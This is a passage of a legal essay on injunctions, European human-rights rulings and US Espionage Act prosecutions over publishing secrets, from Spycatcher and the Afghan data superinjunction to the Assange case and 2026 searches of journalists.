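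New Zealand's judges were more sympathetic in principle. Cooke (1988), in *Attorney-General for the United Kingdom v Wellington Newspapers Ltd*, thought it "anachronistic" for courts to deny themselves the power to protect a friendly country's security. Britain still lost there, and *Attorney-General for the United Kingdom v Wellington Newspapers Ltd (No 2)* (New Zealand Law Reports, 1988) records that it also failed to recover damages or profits. Hong Kong, then a British colony, did grant a temporary injunction, but it was of little use while Americans and Australians could buy the book.

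### Orders against websites

A publisher in 1987 needed a printing press, a distributor and several weeks. Someone outside the court's jurisdiction can now republish a document online in minutes, often before the judge has finished hearing the case.

In February 2008 the Swiss bank Julius Baer sued WikiLeaks, a website for leaked documents, over records from the bank's Cayman Islands business. WikiLeaks did not appear in court, but the Californian company that had registered its web address did, and agreed to an injunction that disabled wikileaks.org. Readers could still reach the site through its numerical address or copies with Belgian and German domain names, and more of them did so because of the news coverage. Two weeks later the judge, Jeffrey White, lifted the order. He doubted that he had jurisdiction, worried about the First Amendment, and saw little evidence that the order would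 achieve its purpose.

The oil trader Trafigura tried to keep the injunction itself secret. In 2006 a contractor had dumped waste from one of Trafigura's ships in Ivory Coast, and the company commissioned a scientific report on the waste. In September 2009 an English judge forbade the *Guardian* to reveal the report or to say that the injunction existed (a "super-injunction"). WikiLeaks posted the report within days. In October the MP Paul Farrelly submitted a parliamentary question that mentioned the order, and the *Guardian* announced that it could not report a question in Parliament. Twitter users found the question within hours. Trafigura gave up a few days later, about five weeks after the first order. The case was one of two that prompted the inquiry that produced the Committee on Super-Injunctions' *Super-Injunctions, Anonymised Injunctions and Open Justice* (2011).

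Publication elsewhere in the United Kingdom can defeat an English injunction. The Hansard Society's *Court injunctions and parliamentary privilege* recounts that a Scottish newspaper was able to name the footballer Ryan Giggs while an injunction protected his identity, because the order covered only England and Wales.

Some courts have responded with orders that apply worldwide. Equustek, a small Canadian maker of industrial network equipment, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of stealing its trade secrets to build a rival product. Datalink ignored several court orders, left British Columbia and went on selling online. Google removed more than 300 of Datalink's pages from Canadian search results, but Datalink moved the material to new pages. In 2014 a judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide, although Google had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court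 of Canada upheld the order 7–2 in 2017, reasoning that most of Datalink's customers were abroad and an order limited to Canada would not stop the harm.

Google then went to a federal court in California, which blocked enforcement in the United States that November. The judge relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for other people's content, and did not rule on the First Amendment. Google also asked a Canadian judge to drop the original order. He refused in 2018 because the American ruling did not require Google to list the sites, so it could obey both courts. A worldwide order can therefore work if it binds a company with a business to protect in the country that issued it. Removing a search listing also does some good even if the website remains, because search engines lead buyers to the product.

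Australia's online regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, had less success against X (formerly Twitter). In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a live-streamed church service in Sydney. The Commissioner ordered X to remove 65 posts with the video. X blocked them for users in Australia, who could get round the block with a VPN. On 22 April a Federal Court judge told X to hide the posts worldwide, but X did not comply. Three weeks later Justice Kennett declined to extend the order. The statute required only reasonable steps, and he did not think it reasonable for an Australian official to decide what people in other countries could watch. He also thought an American court was unlikely to enforce the order. The Commissioner dropped the case in June.

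### When repetition is the harm

An English celebrity whom the courts called PJS kept an injunction even after the secret was published. In January 2016 the Court of Appeal stopped the *Sun on Sunday* from reporting on PJS's extramarital sex life. In April an American magazine, publications in Canada and Scotland, and many websites named PJS. The Court of Appeal decided that the order was now pointless, but in May the UK Supreme Court restored it by four votes to one.

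The majority relied on misuse of private information, a claim that grew out of breach of confidence after Parliament passed the Human Rights Act in 1998. This claim protects people from intrusion as well as from loss of secrecy. Anyone curious in England could find the name online, but front-page stories would still have caused PJS more distress, and PJS's young children would eventually read them. Lord Neuberger said a claim based on confidentiality alone would have faced substantial difficulties. Lord Toulson, dissenting, thought the story was already so widely known that the order had lost its purpose.

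*PJS* is weak support for restricting technical secrets. Republishing a chemical formula doesn't intrude on anyone's privacy, so a government would have to show that each further publication gave the formula to someone dangerous who did not already have it.

### The Afghan data leak

The most successful British injunction in recent times concerned a leaked spreadsheet of people who had applied to move to Britain from Afghanistan. In early 2022 someone working for the government sent the file to a contact outside government. According to Professional Security's *MPs on Afghan data breach*, it appeared to list about 150 applicants but also contained details of more than 18,500 other applications. A court later put the number of applicants at over 33,000. Many had worked with British forces, and the Ministry of Defence feared that the Taliban would kill them.

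The ministry learned of the leak only in August 2023, when part of the file appeared on Facebook. Journalists from the *Daily Mail* and the broadcaster Global alerted it, according to Inforrm's *Law and media round up* (2025). On 1 September it asked the High Court for an ordinary injunction. Ben Wallace, who had just left office as defence secretary, later said that ministers had wanted a four-month injunction. Justice Robin Knowles instead barred everyone in the world who knew of the leak from mentioning the leak or the order. ICLR's *Comments on the MOD Afghan data leak superinjunction case* describes this as reportedly the first super-injunction against the whole world.

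The order held for more than 22 months. A summary of the final ruling, the High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025), names seven media organisations that eventually took part in the private hearings, including the *Times*, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times*. None of them published anything about the matter in that time. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates argued for them in sessions that the journalists could not attend.

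Parliament knew very little, and the Defence Committee complained afterwards that MPs had not been informed. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), the ministry also withheld information from the National Audit Office, which checks public spending. Trafigura's order had collapsed because an MP asked about it in Parliament, but this time MPs didn't know enough to ask.

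Knowledge of the leak spread anyway. By May 2025 a law firm represented more than 600 people who knew there had been some kind of data breach and were thinking of suing. The press still held back. Judges had told journalists that a story might get thousands of people killed, which would make most journalists hesitate even without a threat of prison.

Justice Chamberlain, who took over the case, had doubts about the order from the start. In his first judgment, *Secretary of State for Defence v Persons Unknown* (Chamberlain 2023), he warned of a "scrutiny vacuum" but continued the order. He accepted a real risk that the Taliban did not know about the file and would hunt for it if they did. In May 2024, after a ministry witness was questioned, he decided to lift the order. By then the government had decided to offer about 20,000 people relocation, at a cost of several billion pounds, without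 any public debate. He thought the order probably protected those people on balance, though it might be endangering some of them, and probably harmed the larger group who would stay in Afghanistan. The Court of Appeal overruled him in July and restored the order.

The order ended because the government changed its assessment of the danger. Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant, reviewed the evidence for the ministry and reported in June 2025 that, because the Taliban already had so much data, getting the file was "unlikely to substantially change an individual's existing exposure". He also thought the Taliban were unlikely to target people merely for appearing in it. On 4 July the ministry asked the court to lift the order, and Chamberlain did so, effective at noon on 15 July.

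The order therefore survived in court and kept the leak out of the press, but it may have protected few people. Chamberlain suggested that others should consider whether courts had been right to give such assessments so much weight. The Defence Committee's 2026 findings, *Afghan allies left in danger by years of delay*, accepted that a short period of secrecy might have been justified but criticised the secrecy that followed. Because the information was the government's own, the case is weak evidence of how an English court would treat a private researcher's discovery.

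A narrower ban remains under the High Court's July 2026 order in *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Limited and others* (2026), which forbids anyone from publishing personal data from the file without the consent of the ministry or the person concerned.

### What an injunction needs

The British government had several advantages with the Afghan file that it had lacked with *Spycatcher*, including the small number of known holders. The journalists who had the story worked for a handful of organisations, and officials could serve each of them with the order as they came forward. By contrast, Wright's text had reached publishers in two countries and newspapers in at least three by mid-1987.

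The holders also have to be identifiable and within reach of a court that can fine or imprison them. The *Daily Mail* has offices and assets in London. WikiLeaks had nothing comparable in California, so Julius Baer's lawyers sought an order against the company that had registered its domain name, but that order could not remove the documents. Google was within reach of the Canadian courts but could ask an American court to protect it in the United States.

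One willing publisher abroad is enough to defeat such an injunction. No foreign outlet broke the Afghan story, but an American newspaper that had learned of it could almost certainly have printed it. The order depended on the silence of people it could not bind, and Wright's American publisher had gone ahead with Spycatcher despite the English injunctions.

These three conditions keep information secret. Once information is public, an injunction can stay in force only if repeating the information does further harm, as it did to PJS and still could to the Afghans in the file. The British government tried to meet this condition in 1987 by arguing that an injunction would deter future memoirs. The argument kept the injunction in force for another fifteen months but then failed.

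Technical information that private people have worked out themselves usually fits this last condition poorly. A foreign government that wants a weapon design needs only one copy, so it gains nothing from a reprint in a second newspaper. Reprinting matters more if the danger comes from amateurs, who could follow instructions in a popular magazine but would never find them in an obscure foreign journal. A government could reasonably ask a court to stop the magazine on that ground, but it would need evidence about who had not yet seen the design and a legal claim that did not depend on a broken promise.

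## Limits on secrecy under the European Convention on Human Rights

A British ban on a private researcher's work would also have to satisfy Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, including Britain and Germany. Article 10 protects the freedom to pass on information "without interference by public authority and regardless of frontiers". Its second paragraph lets governments restrict it for listed purposes, such as national security, public safety and preventing the disclosure of information received in confidence. People who have lost in their own country's courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

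### The three-step test

When a government stops or punishes a publication, it has to show the Court that its action was:

1. **Prescribed by law.** People must be able to find the rule and foresee, to a reasonable degree, how a court might apply it.
2. **In pursuit of a legitimate aim.** The aim must appear on Article 10's list.
3. **Necessary in a democratic society.** The restriction must meet a "pressing social need" and be proportionate to its aim, and the government's reasons must be "relevant and sufficient".

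Most secrecy cases are decided on necessity. Britain, the Netherlands, Greece and Switzerland all passed the first two steps in the cases below. The Court gives national authorities a "margin of appreciation", meaning some latitude to judge whether a restriction is needed. The margin tends to be wide in matters of national security, because the Court doubts that it can judge a military threat better than the country facing it. But the Court still reviews the decision, even if independent national judges made it.

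Article 10 does not rule out prior restraints. The European Court of Human Rights noted in its *Spycatcher* judgment that the text mentions "restrictions" and "preventing" disclosure. It added that such restraints need "the most careful scrutiny", especially when they apply to the press, because "news is a perishable commodity" and even a short delay may make a story worthless. Five of the 24 judges signed a separate dissent on prior restraint.

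This standard is much easier for a government to meet than the one the US government failed to meet in the Pentagon Papers case. The argument about perishable news also does little for the author of a technical paper, since a weapon design is as useful next year as it is today. A scientist could answer that she might lose credit for a discovery if publication is delayed by a year, but she would be asking the Court to extend reasoning it developed for newspapers.

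### *Spycatcher* before and after the American edition

The Court judged the English injunctions separately for the periods before and after 30 July 1987, the day the House of Lords restored the full ban. It upheld them for the first period by 14 votes to 10, but found unanimously that they breached the Convention in the second.

In July 1986, when the *Observer* and the *Guardian* first came under the order, Peter Wright's book existed only in manuscript. The Court reasoned that a former senior MI5 officer would probably try to say something new, and that there was "at least a risk" that it would harm the service. It also said that readers can piece together damaging information from details that look unimportant, which is a mild form of mosaic theory. The order let the newspapers keep campaigning for an inquiry into MI5 and ask a judge at any time to lift the ban. The Court conceded that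 a year was a long time for news, but Wright's allegations were already several years old and the newspapers had apparently not asked for a quick trial.

Judge Pettiti, dissenting, thought that an interim injunction lasting more than a few weeks was disguised censorship. His concern was reasonable, because the majority's reasoning allows a government to stop a newspaper from publishing material for a year because of a risk. But that risk was plausible only because Wright had been an insider, and the Court gave no reason to presume a similar risk from a manuscript by someone who had never held a secret.

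Once the American edition had ended the secrecy, the government relied instead on its deterrence argument. The Court, borrowing Justice Scott's words, called this change "a curious metamorphosis". It doubted that stopping two newspapers from publishing would deter anyone more than the steps already taken against Wright, and it noted that the government could sue for a publisher's profits. In his 1987 dissent, Lord Bridge had warned that the government would face condemnation and humiliation in Strasbourg.

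The newspapers also complained of discrimination, because foreign papers on sale in Britain might escape the ban. The Court rejected this complaint, saying that foreign papers were not in a similar situation if they were outside the English courts' jurisdiction.

### A reprint in Amsterdam

The Court considered the information in *Spycatcher* no longer secret after the book had sold hundreds of thousands of copies, but it reached the same conclusion in *Vereniging Weekblad Bluf! v. the Netherlands* (1995) after sales of only a couple of thousand.

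*Bluf!*, a left-wing weekly, obtained a 1981 report by the BVD, the Dutch internal security service, and planned to distribute it with its issue of 29 April 1987. The head of the BVD admitted to the public prosecutor that the items were individually no longer state secrets, if they ever had been, but argued that together they gave an overview of what the service knew and how it worked. An investigating judge had the entire print run seized on 29 April. But the police left the printing plates on the presses, and the staff reprinted the issue overnight. They sold about 2,500 copies in the streets the next day, a national holiday, and the authorities did not intervene for fear of a disturbance.

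Prosecutors dropped the criminal case, but a Dutch court later ordered the seized copies permanently withdrawn. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 1989, reasoning that publication did not necessarily end the need for secrecy.

The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of Article 10 because so many people had read the report or heard about it that the state could no longer justify protecting it as a secret. The government objected that this meant accepting that "crime pays". The Court replied that the Netherlands could have prosecuted the offenders, who would have faced a maximum sentence of fifteen years for divulging such a secret. A publisher who evades a seizure can therefore remove the legal basis for suppressing the text, but may still be prosecuted and imprisoned.

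The ruling helps governments more than its result suggests. The Court accepted that a state may seize printed matter to prevent a punishable disclosure without prosecuting anyone, provided the owner can challenge the seizure in court. It also declined to decide whether the original seizure had been necessary. The Netherlands might have won if the police had taken the printing plates.

The BVD's mosaic argument did little to help it, because the Court treated the admission about the separate items as a reason to doubt that the report was sensitive, along with the report's age and low classification. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, went further in Resolution 1551 of April 2007. It called on states to accept that public information cannot be a state secret, even if someone "collects, sums up, analyses or comments on" it. It also described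 secret decrees that create criminal liability as incompatible with European standards. Both passages could have helped Howard Morland's case, but such resolutions don't bind the Court or the Council's member states.

### The captain's missile study

*Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992) is the closest of these cases to one about privately generated information. Constantinos Hadjianastassiou was an aeronautical engineer and a captain in the Greek air force, where he ran a project to design a guided missile. In 1982 he wrote a report on the project for the air force's research centre. In January 1983, for a fee, he gave a private company, ELFON, another study of guided missiles that he had written himself.

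A military court found that he had passed on all the data in the air force report and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. On appeal, two professors from Athens compared the studies. They concluded that the missiles and methods were different and that the second study was not a copy of the first. Both studies were badly written and contained erroneous aerodynamic data. Some of the theory came from unclassified manuals, although nobody had established that private individuals could obtain them. Still, the professors thought that "some transfer of technical knowledge inevitably occurred".

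The appeal judges then cleared him, by four votes to one, of handing over the technical contents of the air force study. By the same margin, they convicted him of giving ELFON secret "general information" about the missile. They rejected, by three votes to two, his argument that he reasonably believed he could use his own knowledge in a new study. The judges agreed that the secrets were of minor importance and gave him a five-month suspended sentence, less the time already spent in custody.

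The Strasbourg judges unanimously found no breach of his freedom of expression. They accepted that Article 10 covered his technical study even though he had sold it to an arms manufacturer, but they considered the conviction justified for two reasons. Disclosing a state's interest in a particular weapon, together with the corresponding technical knowledge, can reveal how far the project has got and do considerable damage. As an officer in charge of a missile programme, he also owed a duty of discretion about everything connected with his work. The judges did find his trial unfair, because the military court had not given him its reasons before the five-day deadline for an appeal expired.

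### How far the ruling reaches outsiders

Neither of the Court's reasons would apply to a civilian engineer at ELFON who had designed the same missile from the same manuals. She would owe the air force no duty of discretion, and her design could not reveal the air force's progress because she would know nothing about it.

Judge De Meyer stated the rule most bluntly in a short concurring opinion. He wrote that soldiers must not pass on such information without permission, even if it is "the fruit of their own work", and derived this from the special duties of the armed forces. Other rulings have extended such duties to civilians in state service. In 2018 the Court upheld the dismissal of a Romanian official for giving a tabloid documents that he had obtained outside his job, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *European Court of Human Rights rules against public servant disclosing state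 documents*. The duty thus seems to depend on the person's position rather than on how they obtained the document. A contractor's employee who has signed a secrecy undertaking probably falls between the captain and the outsider.

A Council of Europe research report contrasts *Hadjianastassiou* with later judgments in which the Court gave states less room to restrict speech, even in the armed forces. One of those, *Grigoriades v. Greece* (1997), concerned a conscript officer's insulting letter about the army, so it offers little guidance on missile designs.

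A government could still restrict the outsider, because Article 10 does not limit "national security" or "public safety" to information that began with the state. A parliament could, for example, pass a clear law against publishing instructions for making a nerve agent. The government would then have to prove that the information itself was dangerous and still hard to find. None of the judgments discussed here decides such a case, and *Hadjianastassiou* is weak support for assuming that the government would win.

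### Journalists with leaked documents

Someone who never promised secrecy can still be liable for passing on a state secret. In December 1996 the Swiss ambassador in Washington, Carlo Jagmetti, wrote a confidential paper on negotiations over the unclaimed Swiss bank accounts of Holocaust victims. The journalist Martin Stoll obtained a copy and published extracts under the headline "Ambassador Jagmetti insults the Jews". The ambassador resigned the next day. A Swiss court fined Stoll 800 francs for publishing secret official deliberations.

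Swissinfo's *Strasbourg finds in favour of two journalists* reported that a panel of seven judges sided with Stoll by one vote in 2006. The Grand Chamber, the 17-judge panel that rehears a few important cases, reversed that decision in *Stoll v. Switzerland* (2007). The English text of Article 10 refers to information "received in confidence", which suggests that only the person entrusted with it has a duty, while the French text refers to confidential information in general. The judges preferred a reading that covers third parties, including journalists. But they rejected Switzerland's claim that it was protecting national security, and said that governments should invoke that aim with restraint.

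Stoll lost partly because of how he wrote the story. The case summary *Stoll v Switzerland* describes the published extracts as "tendentiously selected". The fine was also small. Five judges dissented.

In 2007 the Turkish magazine *Nokta* revealed that the army's General Staff had been classifying journalists as friendly or hostile. Military investigators searched the magazine's offices and copied the files on its computers. In *Görmüş and Others v. Turkey* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 10 because the search threatened to expose the magazine's sources and deter other sources, and the public had good reason to know about the classification.

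Marian Gîrleanu, a Romanian reporter, received secret military files that had leaked from a Romanian unit in Afghanistan. He showed them to a few other people and told the intelligence service (Open Society Justice Initiative, *Girleanu v. Romania*). Police arrested him in February 2006, and prosecutors later fined him, although he had never published the files. By the time of the fine, the army had declassified them and the prosecutor had found no danger to national security (Marica 2018, *ECHR rules in favor of Romanian journalist*). The European Court of Human Rights ruled for him in *Gîrleanu v. Romania* (2018) and criticised the authorities for negligently letting the files leak (Voorhoof 2018, *European Court of Human Rights*).

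These cases differ from Stoll's because the Turkish and Romanian measures were harsher than his 800-franc fine and neither government could point to much harm. The Court also gives weight to what a disclosure adds to public debate. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), an employee of the accounting firm PwC had leaked clients' tax returns to a journalist. The Grand Chamber found that even a 1,000-euro fine breached Article 10, because the public interest in how multinational companies pay tax outweighed the harm to the firm. An engineer who publishes a chemical process would find that argument harder to make, unless the process proved that an official or a company had lied.

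### What a judgment can do, and when

The Strasbourg Court can declare that a state has breached the Convention and may award compensation and legal costs, but its judgment does not quash a national order or strike down a statute. The state must then comply, under the supervision of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments. The *Observer* and the *Guardian* received £100,000 in costs, less than half of what they had claimed. When the Committee's *Case of Observer and Guardian against the United Kingdom* (1992) dealt with the execution of the judgment, no injunction was still in force.

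Applicants must normally exhaust their appeals at home first, which adds years.

| Case | First national measure | Strasbourg judgment | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Observer and Guardian* | Injunction, June 1986 | November 1991 | 5 years 5 months |
| *Hadjianastassiou* | Conviction, October 1984 | December 1992 | 8 years 2 months |
| *Bluf!* | Seizure, April 1987 | February 1995 | 7 years 9 months |
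| *Stoll* | District court ruling, January 1999 | December 2007 | 8 years 11 months |
| *Gîrleanu* | Arrest, February 2006 | June 2018 | 12 years 4 months |

More recent cases are not obviously faster. A Romanian judge, Vasilică Danileţ, complained to the Court in March 2021 about a penalty for posts on social media. The Court first ruled in February 2024, but the case then went to the Grand Chamber, according to the Court's press release on the *Grand Chamber judgment Danilet v. Romania* (2025). The Court can ask a government to delay acting while a case is pending, but it reserves such requests mainly for people at risk of irreparable harm, such as those facing deportation to a country that practises torture.

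A restriction can therefore achieve its purpose before the Court rules on it. *Bluf!* had ceased publication by the time it won. Article 10 is more useful to a publisher in a national court, where a judge can apply it the same day. In 1987 Justice Scott asked whether there was a "pressing social need" to go on silencing the newspapers, although the Convention was not yet part of British law. The Human Rights Act 1998 in effect made it part of that law. Under section 12 of the Act, a judge may not stop a publication before trial unless the claimant is likely to win, a stricter test than the arguable case that had been enough against the *Guardian*.

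## Prosecuting publishers under the US Espionage Act

A publisher can still be prosecuted after a court refuses to block publication. Justice White warned the newspapers of this when they won the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971). He thought the government had "mistakenly" asked for an injunction and might still win a prosecution. He wrote that he "would have no difficulty in sustaining convictions" on facts that would not justify an injunction. Justice Stewart joined his opinion, and two dissenters, Burger and Blackmun, broadly agreed with this part of it.

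White relied mainly on the Espionage Act of 1917, the chief American law against spying and leaking. Congress had removed a clause from the bill that would have let the President ban newspapers from publishing defence information in wartime. But the senators who objected to that clause still expected editors to be tried for printing the kinds of secrets Congress itself had listed. White concluded that Congress had chosen to rely on criminal penalties as a deterrent.

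### What the Act covers

The provisions that matter most to publishers are in Title 18 of the US Code, the federal criminal code.

| Provision | Information | State of mind | Acts | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| § 793(e) | Documents or information "relating to the national defense" that someone holds without authority | Wilful. For information, as opposed to documents, also reason to believe that it could injure the US or help a foreign nation | Passing it to someone not entitled to receive it, or failing to hand it over to the government | 10 years |
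| § 794(a) | Documents or information relating to the national defense | Intent, or reason to believe, that it will be used to injure the US or help a foreign nation | Giving it to a foreign government, or to its agents or citizens | Life, or death in some cases |
| § 794(b) | Troop movements, military plans and other defence information that might help an enemy | Intent, in wartime, that it should reach the enemy | Collecting, publishing or communicating it | Life or death |
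| § 798 | Classified information about government codes and communications intelligence | Knowing and wilful | Publishing it, passing it to an unauthorised person, or using it to harm the US | 10 years |

Other parts of § 793 cover insiders who pass on secrets they hold lawfully, people who gather defence information for a hostile purpose, and conspiracies to do any of these things.

Lawyers disagree about whether § 793(e) covers newspapers. Justice Douglas pointed out in 1971 that Congress had used the word "publish" in other sections but not in this one. Justice White thought a newspaper could violate it. Section 798 clearly covers newspapers because it explicitly mentions publishing. It also doesn't require intent to harm the country.

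Sections 798 and 793(e) are both poorly suited to privately generated information. Section 798 covers the codes of the United States and foreign governments, so it would not obviously have covered the cipher device that George Davida designed at his university. Section 793(e) depends on "unauthorized possession", which makes sense for a stolen file, but it is hard to say who would have to authorise an inventor to possess her own idea.

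### *Gorin* and *Heine*

In the late 1930s Gorin, a Soviet agent, bought the contents of more than fifty reports, mostly about Japanese activities, from a civilian investigator for US Naval Intelligence in California. The two men argued that the Act covered only the places and things it listed, such as ships and forts. Otherwise, they said, a jury might convict someone for sending a harmless report on crop yields abroad.

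Justice Reed, writing for the Supreme Court in 1941, rejected the argument. He called "national defense" "a generic concept of broad connotations" that covered the armed forces and related preparations for war, and he left juries to decide whether a particular document fell within it. He found the Act clear enough because prosecutors also had to prove bad faith. If there was "no occasion for secrecy", as with reports that the military had published, a sender could hardly intend to give a foreign government an advantage.

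Four years later an appeals court in New York applied that last remark to reports that the defendant, Heine, had written himself. Heine was a naturalised American, born in Germany, who had worked abroad for years for Ford and Chrysler. In 1940 Volkswagen asked him to find out what he could about the American car and aircraft industries. He read magazines, newspapers and technical catalogues, wrote to manufacturers, talked to one or two factory employees, and questioned attendants at the New York World's Fair. He condensed all this into reports on which aircraft American factories were making, where they were making them, and how many people they employed. He posted the reports to addresses in New York and Lima for others to forward to Germany. A jury convicted him of conspiring to violate what is now § 794(a).

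In *United States v. Heine*, Judge Learned Hand (1945) accepted that Heine had collected information so that Germany would know about American defences if war came, but reversed his conviction. The Espionage Act forbids helping a friendly nation as well as an enemy, so a broad reading would make it a crime to send an English reader a railway map or "a work upon modern physics", and Hand refused to believe that Congress had meant that.

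Gorin's case had established that people could lawfully send abroad whatever the armed forces had published. Hand saw no difference between that information and facts the forces had never tried to withhold, and nobody had asked the aircraft makers to keep quiet. Heine had misled some of his correspondents about his purpose, and he had sifted and arranged what he found, but Hand thought neither fact mattered. He reasoned that the Act prohibits passing on certain information, and that putting lawful information into a more convenient form is no crime.

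Hand's ruling comes close to rejecting mosaic theory outright. Judge Warren accepted a version of the theory in the case against *The Progressive* 34 years later, but under the Atomic Energy Act, which has its own definition of a secret. Hand did uphold Heine's conviction for failing to register as a foreign agent, for which Heine had already served his sentence, so the government could punish him for hiding his relationship with Germany but not for the reports.

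The Supreme Court declined to review *Heine* in 1946. The ruling binds only the federal courts of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Another appeals court limited its reach in 2000, in the case against Theresa Squillacote, a Pentagon lawyer who had passed on official documents. It held that an official document may stay protected even if unofficial sources have already printed similar facts, because the document confirms those facts to a foreign government and an outsider's estimate does not.

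### Unpublished discoveries

*Gorin* and *Heine* do not settle what happens when a private person discovers something that nobody has published. Reed's definition depends on the subject of the information, not its origin. Even the narrower definition that Hand considered would have included military aircraft built by private companies. A new missile design by an independent engineer could therefore "relate to the national defense".

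Judge Learned Hand's reasoning in *United States v. Heine* helps a publisher of a privately generated design if the armed forces don't know about the design, because they can't have tried to withhold it. It helps her less once an official has asked her not to disclose it.

The case of the engineer who worked out submarine routes from tide tables and satellite pictures is harder. Like Heine, she used only public sources, but the navy guards its submarine routes, whereas the armed forces were content to leave Heine's facts public. A prosecutor could argue that she deduced a protected secret rather than just rearranging public facts. Her lawyer would reply that Hand asked whether anyone could lawfully consult the sources, and that nobody can obey a law against guessing correctly. The lawyer probably has the better argument, but no appeals court has clearly decided the point.

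### From the *Chicago Tribune* to Julian Assange

In June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known the Japanese plan in advance. Its list of Japanese ships closely matched a secret dispatch based on broken Japanese codes. The government asked a Chicago grand jury to indict, but the navy would not let its officers explain the code-breaking to the jurors, for fear of alerting Japan. The grand jury refused to bring charges, and the case produced no ruling on the law. A prosecutor today could use § 798 against a similar story without proving any intent to harm.

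Samuel Morison, a civilian analyst in naval intelligence, sent three classified satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to the British magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly* in 1984. He was convicted under two parts of § 793 and for theft of government property. The government did not charge the magazine. The Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in 1988, in an opinion by Judge Russell. The decision established, at least within that circuit, that the Act covers leaks to the press as well as spying for a foreign state. Judge Wilkinson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the public's interest in informed debate does not vanish whenever officials invoke national security.

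Prosecutors went further in 2005, when they charged Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, two lobbyists for the American Israel Public Affairs Committee. According to the indictment, the two men had learned secrets in conversation with officials and passed them on to journalists and foreign diplomats. In 2006 the trial judge, T. S. Ellis, ruled that the Act could apply to people outside the government, but he required prosecutors to prove that the government held the information closely, that disclosure could damage the United States, and that the men knew both of these things and knew that disclosure was illegal. Because the information was spoken, prosecutors also had to show that the men acted in bad faith. The government dropped the case in May 2009, citing these requirements and the likely exposure of secrets at trial.

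Ellis's ruling does not bind other judges, but his first condition would protect many inventors, because the government can hardly be closely holding information it has never had.

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, was the first publisher the government charged under the Act for publishing leaked secrets. The May 2019 indictment contained 17 Espionage Act counts. Most were for obtaining documents from the army analyst Chelsea Manning, but three were only for publishing documents that named people who had helped American forces and diplomats. Assange fought extradition from Britain for five years. In June 2024 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose defence information. The judge sentenced him to the 62 months he had already spent in a British prison.

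Assange told the judge that he believed the First Amendment protected what he had done, but accepted that he had violated the Espionage Act. Prosecutors dropped the publication counts as part of the plea deal, and the case ended without a ruling on the constitutional question. Prosecutors can point to Assange as a publisher who went to prison, but they can't cite his plea as a ruling that the Constitution allows such prosecutions.

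### The First Amendment and the cost of a trial

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). Someone illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, and a radio host, Fred Vopper, later broadcast the tape. The Court held 6–3 that the First Amendment protected Vopper because he had played no part in the interception, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and the call concerned a public issue.

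The ruling in Bartnicki v. Vopper helps a journalist who passively receives a secret more than one who asks an official to copy files, which is how prosecutors described Assange. The Court said it was not deciding about trade secrets, and noted that the Pentagon Papers case had left open whether the government may punish the publication of unlawfully acquired information. Two justices in the majority joined a narrower opinion that gave weight to a threat of violence in the intercepted call. A private researcher starts from a stronger position than Vopper because nobody broke the law to get her information, but a court could still find that a weapon design adds little to public debate and does great damage.

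A prosecutor who overcomes these objections still has to prove the case to a jury, and the defendant may threaten to expose secrets at trial, a tactic lawyers call "graymail". Congress responded in 1980 with the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets a judge decide in a closed hearing which secrets the defence needs and approve summaries in their place. If the judge rules that a fair trial requires the original and the government refuses to release it, the judge can dismiss the charges. A trial over privately generated information may also confirm that the author got it right, as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* did.

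### Searches and subpoenas in 2025 and 2026

American prosecutors have therefore concentrated on finding and punishing sources. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi made it easier for prosecutors to demand journalists' records and testimony, according to CBS News' *Justice Department defends decision to subpoena Wall Street Journal reporters*.

On 14 January 2026, federal agents searched the Virginia home of *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson for evidence against Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a Pentagon contractor. They took her phone, two laptops, a recorder, a hard drive and her watch (Los Angeles Times, *Judge bars government from 'wholesale' search of Washington Post reporter's seized devices*, 2026). According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge rejects DOJ request to search Washington Post reporter's electronic devices*, the warrant application did not disclose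 that Natanson was not a target or mention the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which restricts searches for journalists' unpublished work.

The judge, William Porter, decided in February to go through the devices himself. He refused to return them at once, even though he wrote that taking all of a reporter's electronic work "constitutes a restraint on the exercise of First Amendment rights". A search can thus stop a journalist from publishing, at least for a while, without an injunction.

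Perez-Lugones pleaded not guilty to six charges, and his trial is due in February 2027. In May prosecutors argued that he should stay in jail because Natanson still had her job and was willing to accept more secrets, according to Newsmax's *Judge Orders Release in Leak Case Involving WashPost Reporter* (2026). The judge released him under home confinement.

The Justice Department also subpoenaed another *Post* reporter and three *Wall Street Journal* journalists to testify before a grand jury. It withdrew those subpoenas after the newspapers challenged them, according to The Spokesman-Review's *DOJ issued subpoenas to force Post, WSJ reporters to testify*. In July it dropped subpoenas to three *New York Times* reporters after admitting legal errors, according to Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister's *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (2026).

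In November an appeals court told a judge to narrow an order for journalists' LinkedIn records. According to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists' LinkedIn Records*, the order covered 18 months and nearly 1,000 stories, fewer than 5% of which appeared related to the leak. Judge Wilkinson, who had written a separate opinion in Morison's case 38 years earlier, wrote the appeals court's opinion. He allowed the government to seek a smaller set of records.

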